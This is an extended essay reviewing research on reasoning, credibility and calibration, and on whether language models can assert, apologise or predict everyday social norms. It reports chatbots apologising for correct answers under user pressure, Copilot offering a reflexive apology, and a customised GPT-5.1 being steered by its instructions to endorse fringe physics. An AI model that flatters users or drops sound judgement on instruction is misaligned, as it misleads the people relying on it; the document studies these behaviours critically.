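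Even so, it is impressive that groups recognise the right answer, because the student who has it is usually outnumbered. Someone who wants to turn over the 4 has to explain what she would learn from finding a consonant on the other side, and she can't. This works even if nobody thinks worse of her, as long as the others ask for a reason and are willing to change their minds when they hear a good one.

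Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and evaluate the arguments others give them. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they add that people also use reasons to justify themselves, which protects their reputations.

Their theory starts from a problem with communication. People can gain a lot from what others tell them, but a speaker may be lying or mistaken. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term *epistemic vigilance* for people's abilities to avoid being misled, such as checking a speaker's record and whether a claim fits what they already know. Suppose a hunter says that the herd has moved north, and you don't trust him enough to walk all day on his word. If he can point to fresh tracks, you can check the evidence yourself. Reasons therefore let people learn from speakers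 they only partly trust.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be biased and rather lazy when they argue for their own views, because listeners will point out the weaknesses. They should be more demanding when they evaluate someone else's argument. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this by showing people one of their own earlier arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was bad.

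This is good evidence about how people reason now but much weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved. People might equally have evolved to reason about tracks, tools and plans, and later used the ability in arguments. A hunter who wrongly convinces himself that the herd went north goes hungry whether or not anyone argued with him. People might also favour their own ideas because checking everything takes too much effort.

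Arguing doesn't always lead people to the truth either. Political questions often lack an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, as a student can with the card puzzle, and a group whose members already agree may become more extreme as they talk. Mercier and Sperber accept this, and say that reasoning works well when people disagree but share an interest in finding the right answer. Those conditions look a lot like Lerner and Tetlock's.

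I find it harder to see what evidence from solitary thinkers would count against the theory. If someone alone falls for a bad argument, the theory can explain it by the fact that reasoning wasn't designed for use alone, and if she thinks well, as many of Tetlock's participants did, by the audience she was imagining. To rule anything out, the theory would have to predict who will imagine a critic and when. It is more convincing as an account of why explaining yourself to others helps than as a complete explanation of human reason.

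### What confidence costs

Listeners don't always have time to examine reasons, so they also rely on a speaker's record. In *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004), three- and four-year-olds watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which person had been right tended to believe that person about the new object, while the other children trusted both about equally.

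Adults also consider how sure a speaker was. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses who turned out to be wrong about a detail. The error reduced a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that detail than if they had been cautious. Afterwards, the cautious witness could seem more credible overall, even though confident witnesses normally seem more credible. Tenney and colleagues (2011) later found that five- and six-year-olds considered confidence and accuracy, but not how well the two matched.

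A witness who sounds certain puts her reputation at risk, as did the confident advisers in Vullioud and colleagues' experiments. That risk should discourage people from claiming to be surer than they are, but only if others can find out when they are wrong. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they had been. When this feedback was unavailable or cost money, people followed confident advisers regardless of accuracy. They were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser sounded more confident, which made a confident adviser's errors less likely to be discovered.

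Confidence can also bring status. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, asked business students which names and events they recognised from a list that included some invented ones. Students who claimed to know more than they did tended to have higher status in their project groups by the end of term. Their classmates apparently mistook their overconfidence for competence.

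*When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) found that group members still viewed overconfident colleagues positively after being told how well those colleagues had really done. The confident witnesses, by contrast, lost credibility once the truth was known. This may be because a juror wants to know what happened, while a student also wants a teammate who is enthusiastic and willing to take charge.

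Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish two kinds of status. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, define *prestige* as deference that people freely give to someone with valuable skills or knowledge, often because they hope to learn from her, as when an apprentice gives a master carpenter the best seat. *Dominance* is deference that someone gets by force or threat, as when a boy is made to give up his lunch money. High-ranking animals in many other species also get deference this way.

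Dominance and prestige can both bring influence in the same group. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) asked small groups of strangers to agree on which items would be most useful if they were stranded on the Moon. Members whom the others rated as dominant or as prestigious had more influence over the decision, but the others liked only the prestigious ones.

Prestige should encourage calibration better than dominance does, because followers who want to learn have a reason to check whether a leader is right and can leave if she isn't. A subordinate who corrects a dominant leader may suffer for it, so the leader hears about fewer of her mistakes. But followers can give prestige to the wrong person, as the business students seem to have done.

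Expecting tough questions may restrain overconfidence for an hour, as it did in Tetlock and Kim's experiment. Restraining it for longer probably requires an audience that can see people's errors and wants the truth. Weather forecasters can't hide their errors, because everyone can see whether it rained. Yet Nate Silver (2012) reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that when the Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it historically rained only about 5 per cent of the time. The channel exaggerated deliberately, because viewers minded unexpected rain much more than unexpected dry weather.

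## Physicists, a fringe paper and speech that no one answers for

Scientists also rely on one another's records, because nobody has time to check every claim in a field. Late in 2010, a physicist sent the sociologist Harry Collins a paper claiming that the international search for gravitational waves was bound to fail. These waves are tiny ripples in space, and physicists look for them with detectors such as LIGO in the United States, which send laser light along tubes emptied of air. According to the paper, the light could show an effect only if it travelled through a material. Collins calls its author John Clapham, a pseudonym.

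In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes sending the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists. Ten replied. None had seen the paper before or intended to study it further. One had heard of Clapham, and two had heard of the journal. A physicist in the field admitted that the paper looked professional. Only one respondent felt able to dismiss it immediately on purely technical grounds, using calculations he had done years earlier. Others noticed that Clapham mostly cited himself and a few papers in obscure journals, or said that physicists had long ago stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously.

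Collins, who had studied these physicists for decades but wasn't one himself, found he couldn't have used most of their reasons. He had never heard of the journal either, but that is informative only to someone who knows which journals they should have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field looked Clapham up online and saw no obvious warning signs. The specialists had what Collins calls *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by working and talking together and can't fully write down.

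Reputation also affected whose claims physicists took seriously. Joseph Weber started the search for gravitational waves by claiming to have detected them, but other physicists eventually rejected his claims. He still got serious replies to two later unorthodox claims because of his standing. When he published another in 1996, his colleagues ignored it.

The specialists were right about Clapham, since LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 using light that travelled through a vacuum. But some of their evidence was in print. Anyone can count self-citations, and a few respondents searched the web before answering. The main physics preprint server had also put Clapham's 40 most recent papers in a catch-all category that physicists take less seriously. It is hard to know how much weight to give such signs. One respondent pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did.

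### Growing up among people or among texts

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, uses the same idea to explain why ChatGPT could list books he had never written as fluently as real ones. He divides human upbringing into three stages. In *primary socialisation*, a small child learns speech and basic moral concepts from a family or small community. School then adds written language and some technical concepts, and university or an apprenticeship adds specialist skills. A language model starts partway through the school stage and learns only from text.

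Collins speculates that children get their first idea of truth from hearing the same object called by the same name every time. If a parent called a rattle "dog" on Monday and "father" on Tuesday, the child might never learn to name anything. Families and research groups give newcomers a stable world by limiting whom the newcomers listen to. The internet has no such limits, and a conspiracy theorist can attract more followers there than a careful scientist.

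Collins doesn't blame the problem on a lack of consciousness. He thinks a newborn who could somehow read, and who got the whole internet instead of a family, would also fail to form a stable picture of the world. Developers try to fix the problem afterwards with preference training, which he calls retrospective socialisation.

This is mainly an argument for social embedding rather than answerability, because a parent who keeps calling a rattle a rattle isn't punishing anyone, and the child has no reputation at stake. The Romanian fostering trial fits the argument but can't confirm it, because foster care also changed many other things in the children's lives.

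However, the argument seems too pessimistic about text. Collins accepts that models learn fluent English because nearly everyone who writes English online is fluent. By the same reasoning, they should learn that rattles are toys and that people disapprove of breaking promises, because most writers agree about those too. His worry is more convincing where experts are few and cranks write a lot, or where experts haven't yet written anything down.

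### Goats, cars and neutron stars

Collins and Thorne (2026) return to Clapham's paper in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that language models would lack the physicists' grounds for ignoring it, because those grounds come largely from spoken conversation in closed groups. They never gave the paper to a model, but they tested models on other questions.

One question was whether vaccines cause autism. All 19 models correctly answered no, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Collins and Thorne had expected this, because scientists had settled the matter long ago and written a great deal about it.

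To create a new problem, they altered a famous puzzle about a game show hosted by Monty Hall. One of three boxes holds a car, and the other two hold goats. A contestant chooses a box, hoping for the car. The host, who knows what is inside, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to the remaining one. She should accept, because her first choice had only a one in three chance of being right, so the other closed box has the car two times out of three.

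In 2023, the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended swapping, although the contestant could see the car. It later got this version right, and Collins and Thorne suspect that this was because people had discussed the puzzle online or developers had inserted the answer. So in April 2025 they wrote a version in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

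All 20 models that Collins and Thorne tried, among them ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and DeepSeek R1, recommended swapping to get the car. They also explained the original puzzle to some people and gave them the new one. They kept ten of the 14 replies, and all ten mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat. A goat gives milk and meat, and a car is useless without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, which contains a goat two times out of three.

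Two of the four discarded replies gave no explanation, and the other two disputed the original solution. Even if all four count as failures, the people did far better than the models. The people presumably wondered why anyone would mention an apocalypse if it made no difference. Assuming that speakers have a reason for what they mention is a social habit, and it helped in this puzzle, though it may have misled the people who heard about Robert's tennis.

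Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer only because people write down more answers. One of their own examples doesn't fit this conclusion well. Collins had tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He says it remains a puzzle how it did so. Perhaps the model had learned a more general lesson from the glass doors, that a contestant who can tell where the goats are should use that information.

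The apocalypse puzzle can't settle whether newer models still have this weakness. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve it within a year or two of publication, because their training text would then include the answer. A current model that solves it may reason better, or may only have read about the puzzle. A fair test would need unpublished puzzles.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the physicists' case. They asked a panel of unnamed models to write up LIGO's supposed discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the pair's gravitational waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

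A lack of spoken conversation probably doesn't explain this. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, so the models could have learned it from print. The prompt also presented the discovery as fact and asked for an article about it, so the test may partly measure how willing models are to contradict a user.

GPT-5.1 did better on settled questions in the same study. Asked whether a closed mathematical formula can express the fine-structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics, it answered that no valid one exists. Two physicists scored this answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model ten papers by fringe physicists and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. This version answered that a formula can express the constant, and both physicists gave it 0. The result shows how easily someone can override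 the model's judgement, whereas Clapham couldn't have told ten physicists to stop consulting their colleagues. It doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise fringe science, because its instructions ruled out the comparison with mainstream work.

Evidence also suggests that print contains a good deal of what experts know. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested whether models and neuroscientists could tell which of two versions of an abstract gave the real result. The models chose correctly 81 per cent of the time on average and the experts 63 per cent, though the models had never worked in a laboratory or talked informally with scientists at a conference. But choosing between two results is easier than deciding which of hundreds of new papers deserves a week of someone's time, which is the judgement Collins was studying.

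### Can a speaker with nothing to lose assert anything?

Collins's argument concerns what a model can learn. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, that a model could learn everything there is to know about language and still assert nothing, because nobody can hold it to its words. This is the constitutive claim, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. To assert something is to commit yourself to it and be open to challenge.
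2. Only a speaker with something to lose can take on such a commitment.
3. A language model has nothing to lose.
4. A language model therefore asserts nothing, even when it produces exactly the words a person would use.

The philosopher Robert Brandom developed the idea behind the first step in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his account, an assertion changes what speakers may expect of one another. When the colleague said that the airline would refund the fare, he entitled the traveller to rely on the claim and repeat it. He also took responsibility for defending it if she asked how he knew, and committed himself to whatever follows from it, such as that the airline accepts applications after travel. A parrot that has learned to say "you'll get a refund" does none of this, because it doesn't know what would follow from the claim or count against it.

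Language models are much better than parrots at this part of the game. They can list the consequences of a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone raises a good objection. If asserting a sentence required only the ability to reason with it, language models would often count as making assertions.

The argument therefore depends mainly on its second step. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that a reader must care about who she is and what becomes of her to understand even a simple story about guilt or folly. In this sense, a speaker makes a commitment only if she can betray it and betraying it would matter to her.

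Brandom's account doesn't obviously require so much. When a boy keeps crying wolf, the villagers stop believing him, and he loses the power to warn them. That is a sanction whether or not he minds. A chatbot with a bad record can lose people's trust in the same way, even if it doesn't care.

A dying man who names his attacker is a difficult case for the view that assertion requires a real risk of loss. He may not live long enough for anyone to punish him, yet he is surely asserting something. A defender could reply that the man still cares how people will remember him, or that he learned to speak when he did have something to lose. Either reply weakens the second step, because assertion would then depend on what a speaker cares about or how he learned to speak, rather than on whether he can now be punished.

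Browning and LeCun argue for the third step. People's friendships and work depend on a good reputation, so even selfish people usually watch what they say. Chatbots have no goals of their own in a conversation, gain nothing by being honest and don't feel bad about lying. One sign of this is that a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer if a user says it was wrong.

Deb Roy, an MIT professor who studied how his own son learned to talk, makes a similar argument. In *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) writes that social sanctions, legal penalties and loss of reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". In the same passage, quoted by MIT News, he adds that a language model has nothing for these stakes to attach to.

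Roy's statement covers two of the four links of a social consequence: an actor who is identifiable over time and people who change how they treat that actor. An AI system could have both. A company can run thousands of separate conversations with one model and discard each when it ends, but it could also give a system a lasting name, a memory and, as some researchers propose, something to lose. People would still disagree about whether the system cared.

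### Why an apology is harder than an assertion

A user once told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had been wrong and had cost $130. Before it learned what the question had been, Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that such replies aren't apologies, but they are willing to suppose that it can be useful to treat a chatbot's statements *as if* they were assertions. When a friend tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there, the pretence helps you find the right stars, though neither of you has to believe there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, pretending that a chatbot is telling you something directs your attention to a claim about the world that you can check.

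Pretending that a chatbot is sorry doesn't help in this way. An apology is mainly about the person who makes it, so the pretence only leads you to imagine that the chatbot has regret and good intentions. Magnus and colleagues also point out that an apology, like an umpire's decision, is an act that requires a speaker with the right standing. Accepting an apology presupposes that the offender can credibly commit to not repeating the harm.

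That last condition matters most here because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about machine feelings. A man who apologises for bad advice can check the policy next time, but a chatbot's promise is usually lost when the conversation ends, so it doesn't affect what the chatbot tells the next user.

Magnus and colleagues allow one exception. If a more advanced system apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it was right, users could learn something useful about its errors from its apologies, even if nobody was sorry. That would be a form of social calibration, since the strength of the apology would match the size of the mistake.

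### Missing norms and overheard conversations

Most of these arguments concern what a model's words count as, but the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki and his co-authors make a claim about ability. They argue that language models are weak at *social cognition*, or understanding what people think and will do, because the models lack *normative cognition*, which involves treating some behaviour as required and breaches as something to correct.

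Zawidzki's earlier book *Mindshaping* (2013) helps to explain the connection. He argued that people can predict one another largely because they have made one another predictable, by teaching, copying and enforcing norms. If a friend has promised to meet you at six, you can expect her then without a theory of her private wishes, because you both know what a promise requires and she knows you will complain if she doesn't come. A system that didn't grasp this would have to infer her behaviour from her private wishes, and would often be wrong.

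Unlike Haugeland's claim, this one predicts mistakes that researchers can look for. An obvious difficulty is that language models can predict people's judgements of everyday norms very well from text. Zawidzki could answer that predicting a norm is different from treating it as binding. To test this, researchers would have to check both whether a model can name a norm and whether it follows the norm when a user urges it to break it.

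Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is more optimistic about what a model can get from dialogue. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* he argues that much of intelligence consists of conversation, real or imagined, and that statistical learning amounts to understanding in any sense we could test. To continue a quarrel between two sisters convincingly, a model has to track what each believes, including about the other. If learning to do that is enough for social understanding, a model can gain that understanding without facing sanctions from anyone.

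This is a good reply to the claim that models must misunderstand people because they have never faced consequences. It is less effective against Collins, because during pretraining a model only reads other people's conversations. It can't ask one of the sisters what she meant and see her reaction. The reply also doesn't answer the argument about commitment, since someone can understand a promise perfectly without having made one.

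In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use knowledge that others have accumulated. They reject the comparison with a speaker altogether. On this view, a model can give tactful advice without having a conscience because it transmits the judgements of many people who learned tact by living among others.

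Collins and Thorne come close to this position when they write that the intelligence is in the humans. The view fits what models learn in pretraining. But readers can usually blame a book's author for bad advice. A chatbot combines what millions of people wrote into a response that none of them gave, so it has no author to ask for reasons. Even if a chatbot is a cultural technology, someone still has to answer for what it says.

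### Letting the company answer

The company is the obvious candidate to answer for its chatbot's statements. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, and a firm that loses money and customers has a reason to retrain or replace its chatbot. The company and the model together can therefore have the four links, even if the model alone lacks them.

This works best for mistakes that are expensive or embarrassing enough to reach the company. If a chatbot gives a student a slightly overconfident answer about the French Revolution, she may never find out, and the company won't. Holding developers responsible can also be unfair. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* explains that we normally excuse people for events they neither controlled nor could have foreseen, and developers can't foresee everything a learning system will say. A law can make them pay anyway, as an owner may have to pay for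 damage done by a dog. The victim then gets money, but still no one meant what the chatbot said.

So the company's answerability partly addresses the practical worry about speech without consequences, but it doesn't show that the chatbot makes assertions. Similarly, a ventriloquist has to apologise if the dummy insults someone, and that doesn't make the dummy a speaker.

### What the 2023 prediction got wrong

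Someone can have an ability without the status that usually goes with it. A retired referee watching football at home may judge offside more accurately than the official on the pitch, even though her decisions don't count and nobody holds her responsible for mistakes. Similarly, a model might judge what is appropriate, or how sure to be, without being able to make a binding assertion.

Browning and LeCun conflate these two things in their 2023 prediction that chatbots would never converse in a human way "solely by saying statistically likely things". If they meant that such training couldn't teach a system what people find appropriate, the prediction now looks too pessimistic. They expected small changes to a prompt to set off conspiracy theories and racist tirades. Two years later, all of Collins and Thorne's models rejected a well-known conspiracy theory about vaccines. One question on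 a famous topic is weak evidence, but models' success at predicting everyday norms is stronger evidence.

The word "solely" makes the prediction difficult to test on commercial chatbots. They have also had preference training, as Browning and LeCun noted of the first ChatGPT, and that might explain any good manners they show. A fairer test would use models that have only had pretraining. Such models did better in the neuroscience study than versions adapted for conversation, but choosing the right abstract requires knowledge rather than tact. Browning and LeCun had already granted that chatbots were good at tests.

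If they meant instead that norms wouldn't *bind* a chatbot, better text prediction could never prove them wrong. Training on human ratings couldn't either, since it can make polite answers more likely without giving the model anything to lose. On that reading, whether a chatbot can assert anything depends less on how well it talks than on whether anyone can hold it to what it said last week.

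## Predicting 555 everyday norms from text alone

Few people write down that you may chew gum on a bus but not at a job interview. Yet in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) found that four language models predicted the average American opinion on such norms well. Their predictions were closer to the average than the individual opinions of nearly all 555 Americans in the study. If people could only learn these rules by being corrected, the models should have done badly.

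The researchers paired 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a church, a lift and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants. In January 2023, each of them rated how appropriate the behaviour would be in a random selection of scenarios, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from the United States would give, and averaged five answers per scenario.

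The table shows how far each model was from the human average, and how many participants it beat on that measure.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten with estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is fairer, because participants could only give whole numbers. With its estimates rounded, GPT-4.5 lost to two people out of 555.

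### An advantage from aiming at the average

The participants said what they thought themselves, while the models predicted what people think on average. This difference alone could produce a large advantage.

Suppose five people rate whistling in a lift at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so the mean is 5. Suppose also that all five know this and would say 5 if you asked what most people think. But you ask for their own opinions, so they miss the mean by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points. A program that guesses 5.7 misses by only 0.7 and beats four of the five, although all of them could have estimated the average more accurately. The person who answered 5 is unlikely to match the mean in every scenario, so over a few dozen scenarios the program will probably beat her too.

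With about 40 ratings per scenario, the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a person who gave their own opinion would miss the mean by about 1.6 points on average. A model that misses by 0.8 could therefore be more accurate than that person without having any information the person lacks.

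The study's scoring favours predicting the average human opinion, and the researchers told only the models to do that. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about the study, nonetheless calls the comparison rigged in favour of humans, because human opinion defines the right answers.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but think the comparison is still meaningful. In their view, someone who rates flirting at a job interview is mostly reporting what she takes the shared norm to be, rather than her own taste. That is plausible for job interviews but less so for cursing in a bar, where people may know that others disagree.

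In a later study by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people did the models' task of estimating the average ratings for the 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average human. The mismatch in tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the models' advantage, though beating the average person is a much smaller achievement than beating all 555 people in the earlier study. People often gave extreme answers, as if everything were simply right or wrong, even when estimating an average. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from using the scale better rather than from knowing more about norms.

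Models may also be unusually well placed to estimate averages, because their training text contains far more people's opinions than any survey participant had read. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats a model as an aggregator of these opinions, whose answers resemble those of an average contributor.

### Mistakes that models share

GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. The behavior seems unobjectionable. The other three models got this scenario nearly right, but they shared several of GPT-4.5's other mistakes. The table shows how far each model was above or below the human average.

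| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

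Strimling and colleagues suggest explanations that they admit are guesses. People may have thought of hymns and scripture when they rated reading in church, and mumbling may be the considerate way to talk during a film. Fiction may also contain a lot of kissing in cinemas and little about the people in the row behind.

Some of the errors may come from misinterpreted phrases rather than mistakes about norms. A model could correctly rate reading a novel during a sermon, or under the desk in class, as rude and still give a bad estimate because it interpreted the phrase differently than people did.

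The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of about 0.5. This limits the benefit of averaging several models' estimates. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the typical error by √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With *ρ* = 0.5, averaging four models reduces the error by about 21 per cent, and adding more could never reduce it by more than 29 per cent. If people's errors were unrelated, averaging four people's estimates would halve the error, and averaging a hundred would cut it by 90 per cent.

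In the study with 320 people, averaging the models' estimates helped little, averaging people's estimates helped a lot, and mixtures of the two did best. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) also found that groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew, while groups of people kept getting better.

Someone who thinks kissing in the cinema bothers nobody will probably meet a friend who disagrees. If she asks two chatbots instead, both may make the same mistake, and she may take their agreement as confirmation.

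### How much came from text

The study follows a 1974 experiment by Price and Bouffard, including its rating scale, so the models may have come across the design and its results in training. They can't have copied every answer from those results, because the 1974 experiment couldn't have covered selfies or laptops. Errors of four or five points also don't look like recited answers. Comparing the models' accuracy on the old and new behaviours would be a simple way to find out how much the exposure helped.

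Preference training is a more serious problem for the phrase "text alone". Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language is enough to predict norms this well, but all four models were commercial products that had also received preference training. Raters who mark down rude or tactless answers give a model feedback about norms, even if they never judge specific cases such as belching in a lift. However, raters are unlikely to have covered most of the 555 scenarios, so the detailed knowledge probably came mainly from pretraining.

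Even with this qualification, the result counts against the idea that a learner has to suffer sanctions to learn what people disapprove of, since no one has ever shunned GPT-4.5 for breaking a norm. But the result is weak evidence about how children learn, because three-year-olds protest when a puppet plays a game wrongly, and they haven't read anything.

### Ninety societies

Americans write much of the English text online, so their norms may be among the easiest for a model to learn. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The human ratings came from a survey of 25,422 people that Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary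 across cultures*.

Within a typical society, the models were still good at telling more acceptable behaviour from less acceptable, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. However, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that people everywhere mostly agree about which behaviours are more acceptable. A model could therefore do fairly well by giving much the same answers for every country.

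The models did much worse at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average, and the differences they predicted were less than half the real size. GPT-5's correlation was highest for kissing (0.62) and lowest for talking (0.07). People probably write more about foreign attitudes to kissing in public than about attitudes to chatting on a bus.

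Prompting in the local language helped a little. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in Arabic or English. When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia.

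GPT-5 came closer to a society's average than 55 per cent of its respondents did, taking the mean over the survey's 90 societies. Claude Opus 4.6 beat 82 per cent and GPT-5.4 beat 46 per cent, though in one society GPT-5.4 beat only 2 per cent. In the earlier study, the same version of GPT-5 had beaten 99.1 per cent of the Americans. GPT-5's drop is striking because the models again had the advantage of predicting the average, although the two studies used different scales and scenarios.

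The survey samples weren't nationally representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students. This doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

Norms also change over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate what people in 26 of the societies would have said twenty years earlier, and compared the answers with an older survey. Guessing that every norm had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change 56 per cent of the time. Gemini was right 65 per cent of the time, and the other three models scored below 56 per cent. Someone living through such a change can notice when her friends stop objecting to headphones at the table, but a model has to infer it from text written at different times.

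All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did. On a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, the average gap ranged from 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.64 for GPT-5.4. This may be because people complain in writing about what annoyed them but seldom mention what they let pass. A person who relied on these models might become needlessly afraid of offending others. These ratings also don't show whether a model can anticipate who will enforce a norm and how, an ability that *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) treats as part of social intelligence.

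### False beliefs, faux pas and conversation

Tact also depends on what a particular person knows. Complaining about the curtains is harmless unless the man who chose them can hear. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want.

The classic test is a story in which Sally hides a marble and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child passes the test by saying that Sally will look where she left it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 passed such tests, but that models often failed when researchers changed the details, such as by making a container transparent so that the character could see what was inside.

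*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a broader set of tests by Strachan and colleagues, in which faux pas was the only test where the model LLaMA2 outperformed people. This isn't strong evidence of tact, because the speaker in a typical faux pas story doesn't know that the remark will hurt. A model that always answered "she didn't know" could therefore do well without detecting anything awkward. The models tested are also several generations old, so their results reveal little about current ones.

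*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games instead of stories. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so doing well over 150 rounds meant anticipating how it would react to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

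It is much harder to do well in a game like this by remembering a published story. But points are an imperfect measure of understanding an opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more points when the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be. The games also reward outwitting an opponent, which isn't the same as sparing someone's feelings.

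Chatbots have had mixed results on tests of what to say in social situations. Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, reports that three chatbots were better than people at choosing effective responses to difficult situations. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SOCIALEVAL*, had 19 models play the main character in 153 longer, branching scripts, where each choice of what to say leads to a different episode. The average person reached the character's goal more often than the best model, by 17 percentage points in English and 24 in Chinese. The models tended to choose kind and positive behaviour even when it led to failure.

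The human figures come from only 20 graduate students, and the models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since replaced. Newer models might close the gap. Even then, picking from a few sensible lines already written in a script would be easier than live conversation, where the speaker has to come up with a remark, notice if it hurts someone and put it right.

### Knowing a norm and following it

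The norm studies show that models can predict what others find appropriate, at least for the average American judging a short description. They don't test the other three abilities in social calibration. Strimling and colleagues call GPT-4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5, by which they mean that its ratings were closer to the human average. They didn't collect confidence ratings from either model, so their data can't be used to compare confidence with accuracy.

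The researchers also didn't test whether the models improved after being told about their mistakes. GPT-5 did adjust to its opponents in Sohail's games, but it was responding to moves and points, which are much clearer feedback than a friend going quiet.

The models also didn't have to give anything up to follow a norm, so testing whether they would do so requires games in which a player gains by breaking one. *LLM knowledge of social norms* warns against assuming that a model that knows norms is inclined to follow them. It quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with officials in imperial China, who won promotion by writing convincing essays about Confucian ethics. The essays showed that the officials knew what the examiners wanted to read, but not that they would govern by it.

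## Preference training and the GPT-4o rollback

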